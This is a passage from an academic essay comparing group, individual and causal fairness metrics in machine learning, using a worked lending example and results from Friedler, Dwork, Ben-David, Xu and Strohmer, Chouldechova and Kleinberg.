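Binns shows that people can use the different metrics from the same motive, but not that they do. A bank that compares applicants by their raw repayment records may have no opinion on why some people default and may care only about being repaid. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* accepts that both families seek equitable treatment, but holds that their conflicts reflect real disagreements about values. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) is closer to Binns. It treats the families as complementary, with group fairness concerning attributes that should be irrelevant to a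 decision and individual fairness concerning those that are relevant. This works well until a relevant attribute, such as income, differs between the groups, which raises Binns's question of why it differs.

### Two worldviews

Binns's two assumptions have a formal counterpart in earlier work. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision in terms of three spaces, each with its own measure of distance. The *construct space* contains the qualities that the decision maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's perseverance. The *observed space* contains what people can record about those qualities, such as answers to a survey about perseverance. The *decision space* contains the outcomes. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. An algorithm can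 use only the observed space, so anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about how the observed space relates to the construct space.

One worldview is "what you see is what you get". It assumes that some mapping f from the construct space to the observed space roughly preserves distances, so that for every two people p and q

|d(p, q) − d̂(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ε.

Here d is the distance in the construct space, d̂ the distance in the observed space, and ε a small number such as 0.01. If this is true, a procedure that preserves distances between observed features will also treat truly similar people alike, apart from small errors that add up.

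The other worldview is structural bias, which means that observation distorts the positions of groups relative to each other more than it distorts positions within each group. As an example, Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American test-takers. People who suspect such bias often add the axiom "we're all equal", which says that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space:

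W(G₁, G₂) < ε.

W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this axiom, giving the groups similar decisions guarantees *non-discrimination*. By this they mean that the step from the construct space to the decisions doesn't distort the groups' relative positions.

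Non-discrimination in this sense differs from similar outcomes. Suppose two groups differ in the construct space and biased observation exaggerates the difference. Friedler and colleagues show that equalizing the decisions would then discriminate against the group that performs better, while relying on the observed features would discriminate against the other group. Similar outcomes are here a means to non-discrimination that works only if the groups are equal in the construct space.

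The axiom also has a moral reading, on which the groups may differ but the decision maker should treat them as if they did not. Someone might accept this reading because the differences come from things applicants cannot control, such as the quality of neighbourhood schools. The mathematics is the same on both readings. People who accept the moral reading come closest to the goal Poe and El Mestari attribute to the whole field, since they would want similar outcomes even if the data were accurate.

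Friedler and colleagues think the first worldview requires individual procedures and the second requires group procedures, whereas Binns thinks either family can serve either worldview. Binns also writes that Friedler and colleagues do not address how the worldviews relate to the individual/group distinction. This seems mistaken, because they define both kinds of procedure and prove a guarantee for each.

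The disagreement is mostly about where to measure similarity. Friedler and colleagues' individual procedure uses the observed space, where applicants who score 1500 and 1600 are 100 points apart. Binns's adjusted metric is meant to estimate distance in the construct space, where the same two applicants may be equally able. Friedler and colleagues agree that the distance in Dwork and colleagues' definition belongs in the construct space. If a college can estimate that distance well, it can use individual fairness even when the observed scores are biased.

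### Whether anyone can know the construct space

In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari object that construct spaces are unknowable. If nobody can observe creditworthiness to compare it with credit records, the claim that the records distort it rests on an assumption. They add that a decision maker may not care about anything so abstract. A bank may just want to know who will default. And even if someone corrected every distortion, any real differences between the groups would remain. They conclude that the framework is irrelevant to fair machine learning, whose goal in their view is equity.

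The best reply comes from the social sciences, where researchers routinely study constructs they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that these researchers use measurement models, which link a construct to observable quantities through assumptions that other people can examine and test. Even measuring height requires such assumptions. On dating websites, for example, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by larger amounts, so an analyst who treats the errors as random will get the wrong answer. Researchers can find evidence that a measurement treats groups differently without observing the construct directly, and the SAT research is evidence of this kind.

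Concrete standards also have to be measured. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which is not the same as a new offence. Binns gives a lending example in which bank clerks allow men more time to repay, so a man and a woman who pay equally late can end up with different records. Even a bank that only wants to predict default would have to consider whether its records are distorted in this way.

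Poe and El Mestari accept imperfect knowledge elsewhere. They say that nobody can prove a sample is representative, but that data scientists can still estimate differences between groups in the population. It is hard to see why they should not also accept imperfect knowledge of constructs.

Their objection is stronger against "we're all equal". Evidence that a test is biased does not show that the groups would score equally without the bias. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that people often adopt the axiom because they know little about the construct space. The moral reading avoids this problem but needs a moral defence.

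The objection that distorted measurements are irrelevant is weaker, because it assumes the single-conception thesis. They are irrelevant only if the goal of fair machine learning is similar outcomes whether or not the data are accurate.

### Metrics derived from theories of justice

Luck egalitarianism is only one theory of distributive justice. Other researchers start from a different theory and work out which metrics it supports.

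Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe how to derive a choice of fairness metric from the philosopher John Rawls's principles. Rawls allowed social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged most. For a bank, the main consideration is then how lending affects the worst-off group's finances. Simulations suggest that the costliest mistake for applicants is a loan they cannot repay, so the derivation favours equal false positive rates. Demographic parity can hurt the worse-off group by giving its members loans they will default on. In hiring, fair opportunity takes priority over benefit to the worst off, and the derivation favours a causal metric, which tests whether social background affects a person's chances.

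One conception of fairness can therefore support metrics from different families, but the link from Rawls to error rates is indirect. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that Rawls cared about how well off the worst-off group is in absolute terms, and that equal false positive rates are useful only as far as they improve that group's position.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that it is misleading to see group metrics as egalitarian just because most of them require some rate to be equal across groups. A theory of justice specifies what each individual should get. No real system achieves this perfectly, so one also has to check whether its mistakes fall mainly on one group, and they think group metrics are for making this check.

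A bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin illustrates the difference. The two groups get loans at similar rates, with no sign of bias between them, but the result is still unjust if people who can repay deserve loans. In another example, a teacher gives the deserved B to everyone in a large group and a C to equally deserving students in a small one. The grades are nearly right overall, but all the mistakes are in the small group.

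What the groups should have in common then depends on the theory of justice. If everyone should have enough, for example when one pill cures a disease, an auditor should compare the share of each group that gets enough. If the position of the worst off matters most, the auditor could compare the worst-off 5% of each group.

Suppose that, among the two hundred borrowers, justice requires a loan for everyone who would repay. If the bank wrongly refuses a tenth of these good borrowers in each group, it lends to 54 of the 60 in A and 27 of the 30 in B. Good borrowers then face the same rate of wrongful refusal in both groups, as equal opportunity requires. Yet if the bank also correctly refuses everyone who would default, its lending rates are 54% in A and 27% in B.

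Group metrics need not require equality between groups. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a proposal called levelling up, which requires every group to reach some minimum rate. A bank could meet a minimum of 25% while lending to 54% of group A and 27% of group B. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes other alternatives to equality, including one that judges a system by how well the worst-off group does. Such metrics fit awkwardly with even the weak reading of the single-conception thesis, because a group's minimum does not depend on how any other group fares. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly treats the most popular group metrics as instances of a broader scheme in which users must make their moral choices explicit.

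These derivations do not give each theory a fixed formula. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan give counterexamples to several proposed pairings. In one, a law school wants to be counterfactually fair and selects applicants by whether they passed pre-law courses. The applicants were randomly assigned to two racially integrated high schools, and only one of those high schools offers the courses. Race does not determine who had access to the courses, but half the applicants may lose out through bad luck. Because that luck is unrelated to race, counterfactual fairness does not detect what a luck egalitarian would consider an injustice.

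### A world in which the metrics agree

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, seem to offer better evidence for unity. They imagine a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the sensitive attribute has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. They argue that demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity, counterfactual fairness and individual fairness all hold in that world.

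To approximate this world, they use two methods that alter the data before training. One of them, warping, gives a member of the disadvantaged group the value that a person of the same rank has in the other group. They tested both methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the White applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. In the table, a fairness score of 1 means no gap between the groups, and AUC measures how well the model ranks approved applicants above rejected ones.

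| Data | Demographic parity | False positive rates | False negative rates | Predictive parity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Altered with fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Altered by warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

The metrics agree because Leininger and colleagues designed a world with equal base rates. They justify this by assuming that discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference between the groups, an assumption that resembles "we're all equal". Someone who accepts part of the difference as legitimate would want a different world. Leininger and colleagues mention a version that keeps some causal effects of the sensitive attribute, but if these effects leave the base rates unequal, the metrics are no longer guaranteed to agree.

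The experiment measures only group metrics, so the claims about counterfactual and individual fairness rest on the theoretical argument. The high scores are for predictions on altered data. The outcome in the mortgage records is whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it.

### Consequences for the single-conception thesis

Binns's argument supports Poe and El Mestari's complaint that the usual families are a poor guide to moral disagreement. Two colleges that both use individual fairness, one with raw scores and the other with adjusted scores, may disagree more than a college that uses adjusted scores and one that uses demographic parity do.

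But the argument weakens the middle reading of their thesis, that every metric is meant to make rates of favourable decisions similar. A luck egalitarian can use metrics from either family and still regard very different rates as fair if they result from people's choices. This objection holds even if the thesis is limited to what the metrics technically define, because a formula has no goal apart from people's reasons for using it.

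The thesis fits best where people believe that the groups are equal, or that decision makers should treat them as equal. Friedler and colleagues found this assumption behind much of the early work on group fairness, so Poe and El Mestari may be right about a large part of the field. Whether they are right about a given researcher depends on what she would say about the base rates of 60% and 30% once she knew why they differed.

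## The view that the families differ in kind

Binns thinks that one moral concern can lead people to either group or individual fairness metrics. Other researchers see a deeper split. They think group metrics describe how a decision maker treats a population, individual metrics describe how it treats particular people, and neither can replace the other. If they are right, similar outcomes across groups can be the goal of only some fairness metrics.

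### Equal rates and unfair decisions

Dwork and colleagues made an early case for this view in the paper that introduced the Lipschitz condition. They give three examples in which demographic parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view.

An employer who wants to keep discriminating against a group could deliberately hire its unqualified members. The hiring rates would match, and when the new employees did badly, the employer could claim that the group isn't worth hiring. A less malicious version apparently happens in real hiring. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, so the firm meets that number but takes little care to invite the best ones.

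Something similar could happen to the two hundred borrowers. Suppose the bank lends to 40 people in each group. In A it picks people who would repay, and in B it picks people who would default. The lending rate is 40% in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But the bank has refused all 30 people in B who would have repaid, and has given 40 others a debt they can't pay. If it had picked at random in B, about 12 of the 40 would repay, and about 18 good borrowers would still be refused. Both schemes violate equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among the people who would repay. The example therefore counts against demographic parity, but not against every group metric.

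Another example involves no bad intentions. In a minority culture, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of society it is the other way round. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among finance students. It may hire from both groups at the same rate and still choose the less talented members of the minority. Hiding group membership from the employer wouldn't help, since its mistake is to ignore that membership.

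In the remaining example, an advertiser must serve HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at equal rates but wants to avoid the subgroup with AIDS. It can put everyone with AIDS into one category, add the same proportion of HIV-negative people, and refuse to do business with that category. It then serves both groups at equal rates while excluding everyone with AIDS.

Better group metrics or smaller groups don't address unfairness within a group, though someone who thinks fairness means similar group outcomes could propose them for these cases. Suppose two applicants from A are almost identical as borrowers, and the bank lends to one and refuses the other on a whim. If the bank had chosen the other applicant, no group's lending rate would have changed. Someone whose only goal is similar outcomes across groups therefore has no objection, but the Lipschitz condition rules out treating the two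 so differently. *Fairness in Learning* (2016) similarly points out that demographic parity can fail to prevent discrimination against individuals even where the most accurate classifier satisfies it.

Dwork and colleagues saw that individual fairness can also fail to prevent discrimination against a group. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 belong to a minority. Their credit scores form two clusters. The low-scoring cluster contains 90 people from the minority and 90 from the majority, and everyone else is in the high-scoring one. Because the clusters are far apart, a lender can show each a different loan advertisement and still treat similar people alike. A lender who dislikes the minority could therefore show the low-scoring cluster an openly hostile message instead, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority without violating individual fairness.

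For such cases, they propose a procedure that requires demographic parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. They would have had little reason to combine the two requirements if they had thought of either as a version of the other.

### A test based on evidence

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, look for a general property that separates individual from group fairness. In their opening example, a university rejects a student who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. This suggests that the university made a mistake, but doesn't show that it acted unfairly. The student's complaint becomes more convincing if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

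From this they conclude that every notion of fairness has to compare people. In their formal version, a fairness notion takes a population and a decision rule and returns a verdict of fair or unfair. It has to meet two conditions:

- If everyone in the population has the same features, so that there is nobody to compare, the verdict must be "fair".
- The verdict on a given population may depend only on the decisions about people who occur in it.

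Individual notions also have what Ben-David and colleagues call the finite evidence property. There is a fixed number k such that, whenever a rule is unfair, some set of at most k people is enough to prove it. A set counts as proof only if every rule that decides those people's cases in the same way is also unfair, in every population that includes them.

Two people are enough to show a violation of the Lipschitz condition. Suppose Ann and Bea are at a distance of 0.1, and the bank gives Ann an 80% chance of a loan and Bea a 50% chance. The gap of 0.3 is larger than the distance, so the bank violates the condition, no matter how many other applicants it has or how it treats them.

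Demographic parity, by contrast, compares groups' lending rates. Suppose Ann, from group A, gets a loan and Bea, from group B, doesn't. If nobody else applies, the lending rates are 100% for A and 0% for B. If Alan from A and Ben from B also apply, and the bank refuses Alan and lends to Ben, both rates are 50%. The bank then satisfies demographic parity, although it has not changed its decision about Ann or Bea.

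Larger sets of people can't prove a violation either. For each person in a set that seems to prove one, we can add a counterpart from the other group about whom the bank makes the same decision. The two groups then have the same number of members and the same number of loans, so their approval rates match. For equalized odds, each counterpart must also have the same repayment outcome, and then the true positive and false positive rates match as well. Even the full list of two hundred borrowers doesn't prove a violation in this sense, because adding two hundred more could make the rates match.

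The difference affects what Bea can show if she complains about the bank's decision. An individual metric lets her compare her treatment with Ann's. With a group metric, she can show that the bank lends to her group less often, but not that it should have lent to her. Ben-David and colleagues describe this as a common struggle for members of marginalized groups.

### Which notions pass

Ben-David and colleagues apply the test to seven notions of fairness.

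| Notion | Usual family | People needed to prove a violation | Uses actual outcomes, such as repayment | Has a direction of unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based (the Lipschitz condition) | Individual | 2 | No | No |
| Pairwise | Individual | 2 | No | No |
| Meritocratic | Individual | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Individual | Number of features + 2 | No | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Group | No fixed number | No | No |
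| Equalized odds | Group | No fixed number | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | Group | No fixed number | Yes | Yes |

Pairwise fairness replaces the distance d with a list of pairs of people whom experts judge similar. Meritocratic fairness, from *Fairness in Learning*, forbids preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one.

Convexity, a new proposal, requires that anyone whose features lie between those of successful applicants should also succeed. Suppose a bank looks at income and savings (both in thousands) and lends to three people with 30 and 10, 50 and 10, and 40 and 30. Plotted on a chart, these form a triangle, and an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 15 falls inside it. If the bank refuses her, these four cases are enough to show that it violates convexity. With two features, any violation can be shown with at most four people, and each additional feature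 raises that limit by one.

The last column matters because Ben-David and colleagues think that a meaningful individual notion must identify who is mistreated. The original Lipschitz condition implies that the bank treats Ann and Bea too differently, but not that Bea is the one mistreated. Adding that a loan is better than a refusal easily fixes this.

The finite evidence property concerns a fairness notion's form, not its merit. A rule that people with the same shoe size must get the same decision would qualify as an individual notion, because two such people with different decisions would prove a violation. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient.

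The result for the Lipschitz condition also assumes that d stays the same when the population changes. The bank described earlier violates this assumption because it compares applicants by rank within their own group. If twenty better applicants join group B, its tenth-best applicant becomes the thirtieth, and the bank no longer matches her with the tenth-best in A. So this version of individual fairness fails the test. It is also the version that supported Poe and El Mestari's argument, because it equalizes the groups' expected lending rates. At least in this example, the individual metric produces similar group outcomes by taking the whole group into account.

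Ben-David and colleagues also build a group measure from individual complaints. An auditor can count the members of each group who can point to a comparable person whom the bank treated better, and then compare the groups. This could show that mistreatment falls mainly on B, and would identify the people affected. But the auditor would be comparing rates of mistreatment, not rates of favourable decisions. By the meritocratic standard, a bank that lends to exactly the 60 people in A and the 30 in B who would repay mistreats nobody in either group.

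### Where counterfactual fairness would fall

Counterfactual fairness is not among the seven notions, so its place has to be inferred from the definitions.

Read literally, the definitions imply that counterfactual fairness is not a notion of fairness. In the toy model from the first section, the bank refuses a woman from B who earns 30, although she would have earned 40 and got the loan if she had belonged to A. If she is the only applicant, Ben-David and colleagues' definition requires the verdict "fair", but the bank's rule is counterfactually unfair. The counterfactual verdict also depends on how the bank would treat someone who earns 40, even though nobody in this population does. The exclusion of counterfactual fairness seems a good reason to loosen the definition.

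One could class counterfactual fairness with the individual notions by counting an applicant's counterfactual self as a second person. Those two people would then be enough to prove a violation, whoever else applied. This works only if the causal model is fixed in advance. If the auditor estimates the effect of group membership from the applicants' own data, new applicants could change the estimate and invalidate the proof.

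*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* similarly describes a counterfactual version of individual fairness as a special case of the Lipschitz condition. However, its formula compares each person with a counterpart who differs only in the sensitive attribute, so it leaves out the causal consequences of changing that attribute, which distinguish counterfactual fairness.

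The test would group causal metrics that compare groups with group fairness. One of them requires the lending rate to be the same if everyone were in A as if everyone were in B. These rates are averages over the population, so some people's gains from being in A can cancel out other people's losses. The test therefore splits the causal family, so it supports a difference in kind between group and individual fairness but doesn't make causal fairness a third kind.

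### How strongly the metrics conflict

If group and individual metrics differ in kind, they should conflict in practice. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review from February 2026, concludes that the two kinds of metric are mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases. It covers 16 works that deal with both kinds of fairness but doesn't estimate how often conflicts occur or how large they typically are. The evidence is also narrow, since three datasets (Adult, German Credit and COMPAS) each appear in about half of these works.

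The main argument for incompatibility concerns a bank that corrects a finished model's scores. Suppose the scores in group A are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and those in an equally large group B from 0.2 to 0.6. The smallest correction that gives both groups the same distribution lowers every score in A by 0.1 and raises every score in B by 0.1. An applicant from A and one from B who both started at 0.5 now have 0.4 and 0.6. The distance between them was zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows no gap between their new scores, however large the constant L is. Even a correction half as large would put their scores 0.1 apart.

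Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove this more generally. They consider a series of compromises running from the original predictions to full demographic parity, each of which loses as little accuracy as possible for the parity it achieves. Under mild assumptions, all of them except the original predictions violate the Lipschitz condition. They consider only these compromises because a useless model can satisfy both requirements, for example by giving everyone the same score.

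Xu and Strohmer then try a looser standard of individual fairness, under which two people whose predictions start less than ε apart must end up less than δ apart. This allows people with the same qualifications but different group membership to receive somewhat different predictions. They test the standard by predicting the grades of 20,454 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 American communities. At the three tolerances they choose, predictions can move 30%, 60% and 90% of the way to demographic parity and still be guaranteed to meet the looser standard.

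These percentages follow directly from the tolerances, which Xu and Strohmer set at 30%, 60% and 90% of the amount that would guarantee full compatibility. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the two kinds of fairness conflict. The full amount is more informative. For the law students, with a linear model, δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.92 on the scale of the predictions, and for the communities by about 2.09. The guarantee has to cover the largest change that any person's prediction might undergo, and most predictions would probably change much less. Before any correction, the disparity between white and non-white students was only about 0.10 by Xu and Strohmer's measure.

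The review also reports evidence against a general conflict. Some methods train a model with one penalty for group unfairness and another for individual unfairness, and at some settings both kinds of fairness improve together. One work it covers suggests that certain trade-offs come from biased data rather than mathematics.

Conflict alone wouldn't show that the metrics have different goals, since two medical tests for the same disease can disagree. But better measurement should bring the medical tests closer together, and it need not do that for the fairness metrics. Suppose the bank knows exactly who will repay and wants to make 90 loans while satisfying demographic parity. It has to lend to 45 people in each group, which means refusing 15 good borrowers in A and lending to 15 people in B who will default. If d measures only the chance of repayment, the bank treats identical borrowers differently,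 even though it predicted correctly whether each of them would repay.

The result depends on d. Binns regards such conflicts as artefacts of applying the metrics bluntly, and the earlier example with scores shows what he could mean. Suppose the bank believes that bias has lowered every score in B by 0.2, and defines d accordingly. An applicant from A with 0.6 and one from B with 0.4 then count as identical, and the correction gives both 0.5. The two applicants who started at 0.5 now count as 0.2 apart and end up exactly 0.2 apart, so full demographic parity satisfies the Lipschitz condition here. Xu and Strohmer's theorem doesn't cover this case, because their definition compares people by their qualifications or original predictions regardless of group.

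### One formula for several families

Some researchers have found formulas that cover both group and individual fairness, which might suggest that the two are less different than they seem.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness as stability. A model is fair if its predictions change little when the population changes in specified ways, which they call perturbations. In their general definition, a model h is ε-stable if

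sup Δ(h; (𝒟, P)) ≤ ε.

Here 𝒟 is a population, P is a perturbation of it, and Δ measures how much the predictions for the two populations differ. "Sup" means the limit applies even to the worst case.

To get individual fairness, they start with populations of one person and let the perturbation turn her into anyone within a distance ρ of her. They prove that a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L exactly when, for every ρ, no such change alters the prediction by more than Lρ. With L = 1, turning a borrower into someone at a distance of 0.1 can change her chance of a loan by at most ten percentage points. The result nearly restates the Lipschitz condition, because the person before the change and the person after it are a pair of people.

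To get demographic parity, they change the size of the groups and leave the people within each group as they are. If π is the share of group B in the population, and r_A and r_B are the two lending rates, the overall lending rate is

r_A + π(r_B − r_A).

A bank that lends to exactly the people who would repay lends to 60% of group A and 30% of group B. It would lend to 57% of a population that is 10% B, and to 33% of one that is 90% B. The overall rate stays constant as B's share changes only if the two groups' rates are equal. The most it can change is 30 percentage points, which is the gap in demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the perturbation changes B's share among the people who would repay. The bank lends to all of them whatever that share is, so it is perfectly stable.

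This approach has a practical benefit. A bank that satisfies demographic parity in one city will lend at the same overall rate in another city where the groups differ in size, as long as the people within each group are alike in both places. This is a reason to want demographic parity that has little to do with the usual moral arguments. But Taturyan and colleagues' training method covers only group fairness, so in practice the two families remain separate even here.

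The general definition is also too broad to show that the families share a conception of fairness. If the perturbation changes applicants' ability to repay, a bank is stable only if it ignores whether people can repay, and few would call that fair. Taturyan and colleagues want perturbations that "reflect social considerations", but someone has to decide which ones do. The evidence test also gives different results within their framework, because evidence from two people can be enough to prove that a model is unstable when individuals change, but no fixed number of people is enough to prove that it is unstable when group sizes change.

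Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, offer an even more general framework, which extends the one in their *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*. The new framework consists of agents, resources, their attributes, and an outcome that records who receives what. A fairness measure is any function that gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1.

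Both versions use an example with six loan applicants, A to F. D, E and F have a protected attribute that should be irrelevant, and B, C, E and F have an attribute that is essential for getting a loan. Group fairness requires the same approval rate for A, B and C as for D, E and F. Individual fairness requires the same decision for any two applicants who both have the essential attribute or both lack it. Lending to B, C, E and F gives each group two loans and satisfies both requirements, but only because the essential attribute is equally common in the two groups.

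The 2026 version adds a result about envy. An outcome is *envy-free* if nobody prefers what someone else received to what they got. Mendez and Kampik argue that individual fairness guarantees envy-freeness among people with the same relevant attributes, and that group fairness guarantees it among people who differ only in the protected attribute. If both claims were true, envy-freeness might be the conception that the two families share.

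The claim about group fairness appears to be mistaken. Suppose the lender approves A, B, D and F. Two of the three applicants in each group then get loans, so group fairness holds. But B gets a loan and E doesn't, although both have the essential attribute and they differ only in the protected one. E therefore has good reason to envy B. The proof assumes that group fairness entitles E to what B received, but equal averages don't entitle any particular person to anything. Dwork and colleagues' examples exposed this weakness.

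Mendez and Kampik's formula for individual fairness is also flawed, because it compares only people who are alike in the essential attribute. They say that lending to D but not to F violates it, since only F has the attribute, but that difference means the formula doesn't compare the two. A lender could approve A and D, who lack the attribute, refuse the four who have it, and still satisfy the formula. The formula doesn't specify a direction of unfairness, which Ben-David and colleagues think an individual notion needs.

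Another of Mendez and Kampik's results shows that a common formula is little proof of a common conception of fairness. They prove that equality, where everyone receives the same amount, can always be rewritten as strict equity, where everyone receives exactly what they need. The two can be very different policies. Dividing Australia's child care subsidy equally would give each family about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, whereas the actual subsidy depends on income. The proof picks one person and defines everybody's need as the amount that person received, which is mathematically correct but not a definition that anyone who cares about need would accept.

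Poe and El Mestari call individual fairness empty because someone else has to supply the distance d. By that standard, a formula that leaves the perturbation or the relevant attribute open is also empty, so it cannot be the conception that the families share. However, different choices of distance, perturbation or relevant attribute do not prove different moral aims. A bank that believes the groups are equally creditworthy might, for that reason, both ask for stability under changes in group size and set d to correct for biased scores.

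## Whether the group metrics themselves seek similar outcomes

The standard group metrics all compare rates between groups, so the single-conception thesis ought to be easiest to defend within group fairness, but the rates they compare are different. Demographic parity compares the overall rates at which people get loans. Equalized odds compares lending rates separately among people who would repay and among people who would default, and predictive parity compares repayment rates among borrowers. The example of the two hundred loan applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay, shows how different these requirements are.

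### Five ways to lend

A bank that perfectly predicts who would repay and lends to exactly those people satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity but misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. If it still made 90 loans but split them equally between the groups, as in the earlier example, it would refuse 15 good borrowers in A and lend to 15 future defaulters in B. It would get 170 of its 200 decisions right, an accuracy of 85%.

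The table adds two other ways of lending equally and a bank with imperfect forecasts.

| Loans in A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Borrowers who repay, A / B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30, perfect forecast | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| 45 / 45, repayers first | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | 100% / 67% | 85% |
| 30 / 30, repayers first | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 85% |
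| 60 / 60, repayers first | 100% / 100% | 0% / 43% | 100% / 50% | 85% |
| 64 / 32, imperfect forecast | 80% / 80% | 40% / 11% | 75% / 75% | 79% |

If the bank gives both groups the same number of loans, any number from 30 to 60 per group leads to 30 wrong decisions in total, so the bank can't choose between them on accuracy. But the number does affect who is harmed. At 30 loans per group, 30 good borrowers in A are refused loans, while at 60, 30 people in B get a debt they can't pay. Both options satisfy demographic parity, but the first also satisfies predictive parity and the second also satisfies equal opportunity.

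It cannot hold alongside equalized odds unless the bank's forecasts are useless. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then its lending rate is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the gap between the lending rates is

(0.6 − 0.3) × (TPR − FPR).

Under equalized odds, the gap in lending rates is zero only if the bank lends to future defaulters as readily as to people who would repay. A bank that can tell them apart at all must lend to A more often than to B to satisfy equalized odds, and the gap grows as its forecasts improve. Equalized odds would therefore be a poor choice for someone who wanted similar lending rates.

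The formula also partly supports Poe and El Mestari. The gap can never exceed 30 points, so equalized odds limits how far lending rates may differ, which is roughly what they mean by a measure of acceptable dissimilarity. Predictive parity has no such limit. A bank could make 80 loans in A, of which 60 people repay, and four in B, of which three people repay. Three quarters of the borrowers in each group repay, so the bank satisfies predictive parity with lending rates of 80% and 4%.

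One group metric requires the bank to lend to the two groups at different rates. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) lists eleven candidate criteria, one of which is that the ratio of favourable predictions to people who actually qualify be the same in each group. If 60 people qualify in A and 30 in B, a bank that makes 60 loans in A must make 30 in B. Lending to 45 people in each group would fail, because the ratio would be 0.75 in A and 1.5 in B.

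### Why the metrics conflict

The bank with imperfect forecasts satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, but its false positive rates are far apart. Chouldechova showed that this is unavoidable. In a group of N people, the bank lends to TPR × p × N people who repay and to FPR × (1 − p) × N who default. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of borrowers who repay. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among borrowers is then (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

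FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but the base rate p is not, FPR has to differ, unless PPV is 100% or, trivially, the bank lends to no good borrowers. With a PPV of 0.75 and a TPR of 0.8, FPR is 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 40% in A and 3/7 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 11% in B. The bank lends to 48 good borrowers and 16 defaulters in A, and to 24 good borrowers and eight defaulters in B. Someone who would default is about three and a half times as likely to get a loan if he belongs to A.

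The same arithmetic explains much of the COMPAS dispute. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if high-risk ratings had been correct equally often for both races and had covered the same share of each race's reoffenders, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also rated a larger share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high-risk.

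Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. Calibration requires that, of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% would repay. The other two require the average score of good borrowers to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of defaulters. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who would repay, so

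60y + 40x = 60 and 30y + 70x = 30.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is a perfect forecast. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and the bank could satisfy both by giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two exceptions, and that a model which nearly satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of them.

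### Rival measures of one aim

Metrics that cannot be satisfied together may still express the same conception of fairness, because measures of a single aim can conflict even when both are exact. For example, suppose a company wants to pay men and women equally, but women work fewer hours on average. If it equalizes average pay per hour, average pay per year will differ. Two managers who disagree about which to equalize may both want equal pay. The impossibility results therefore rule out only the strict sense of sameness, in which the same models satisfy both metrics.

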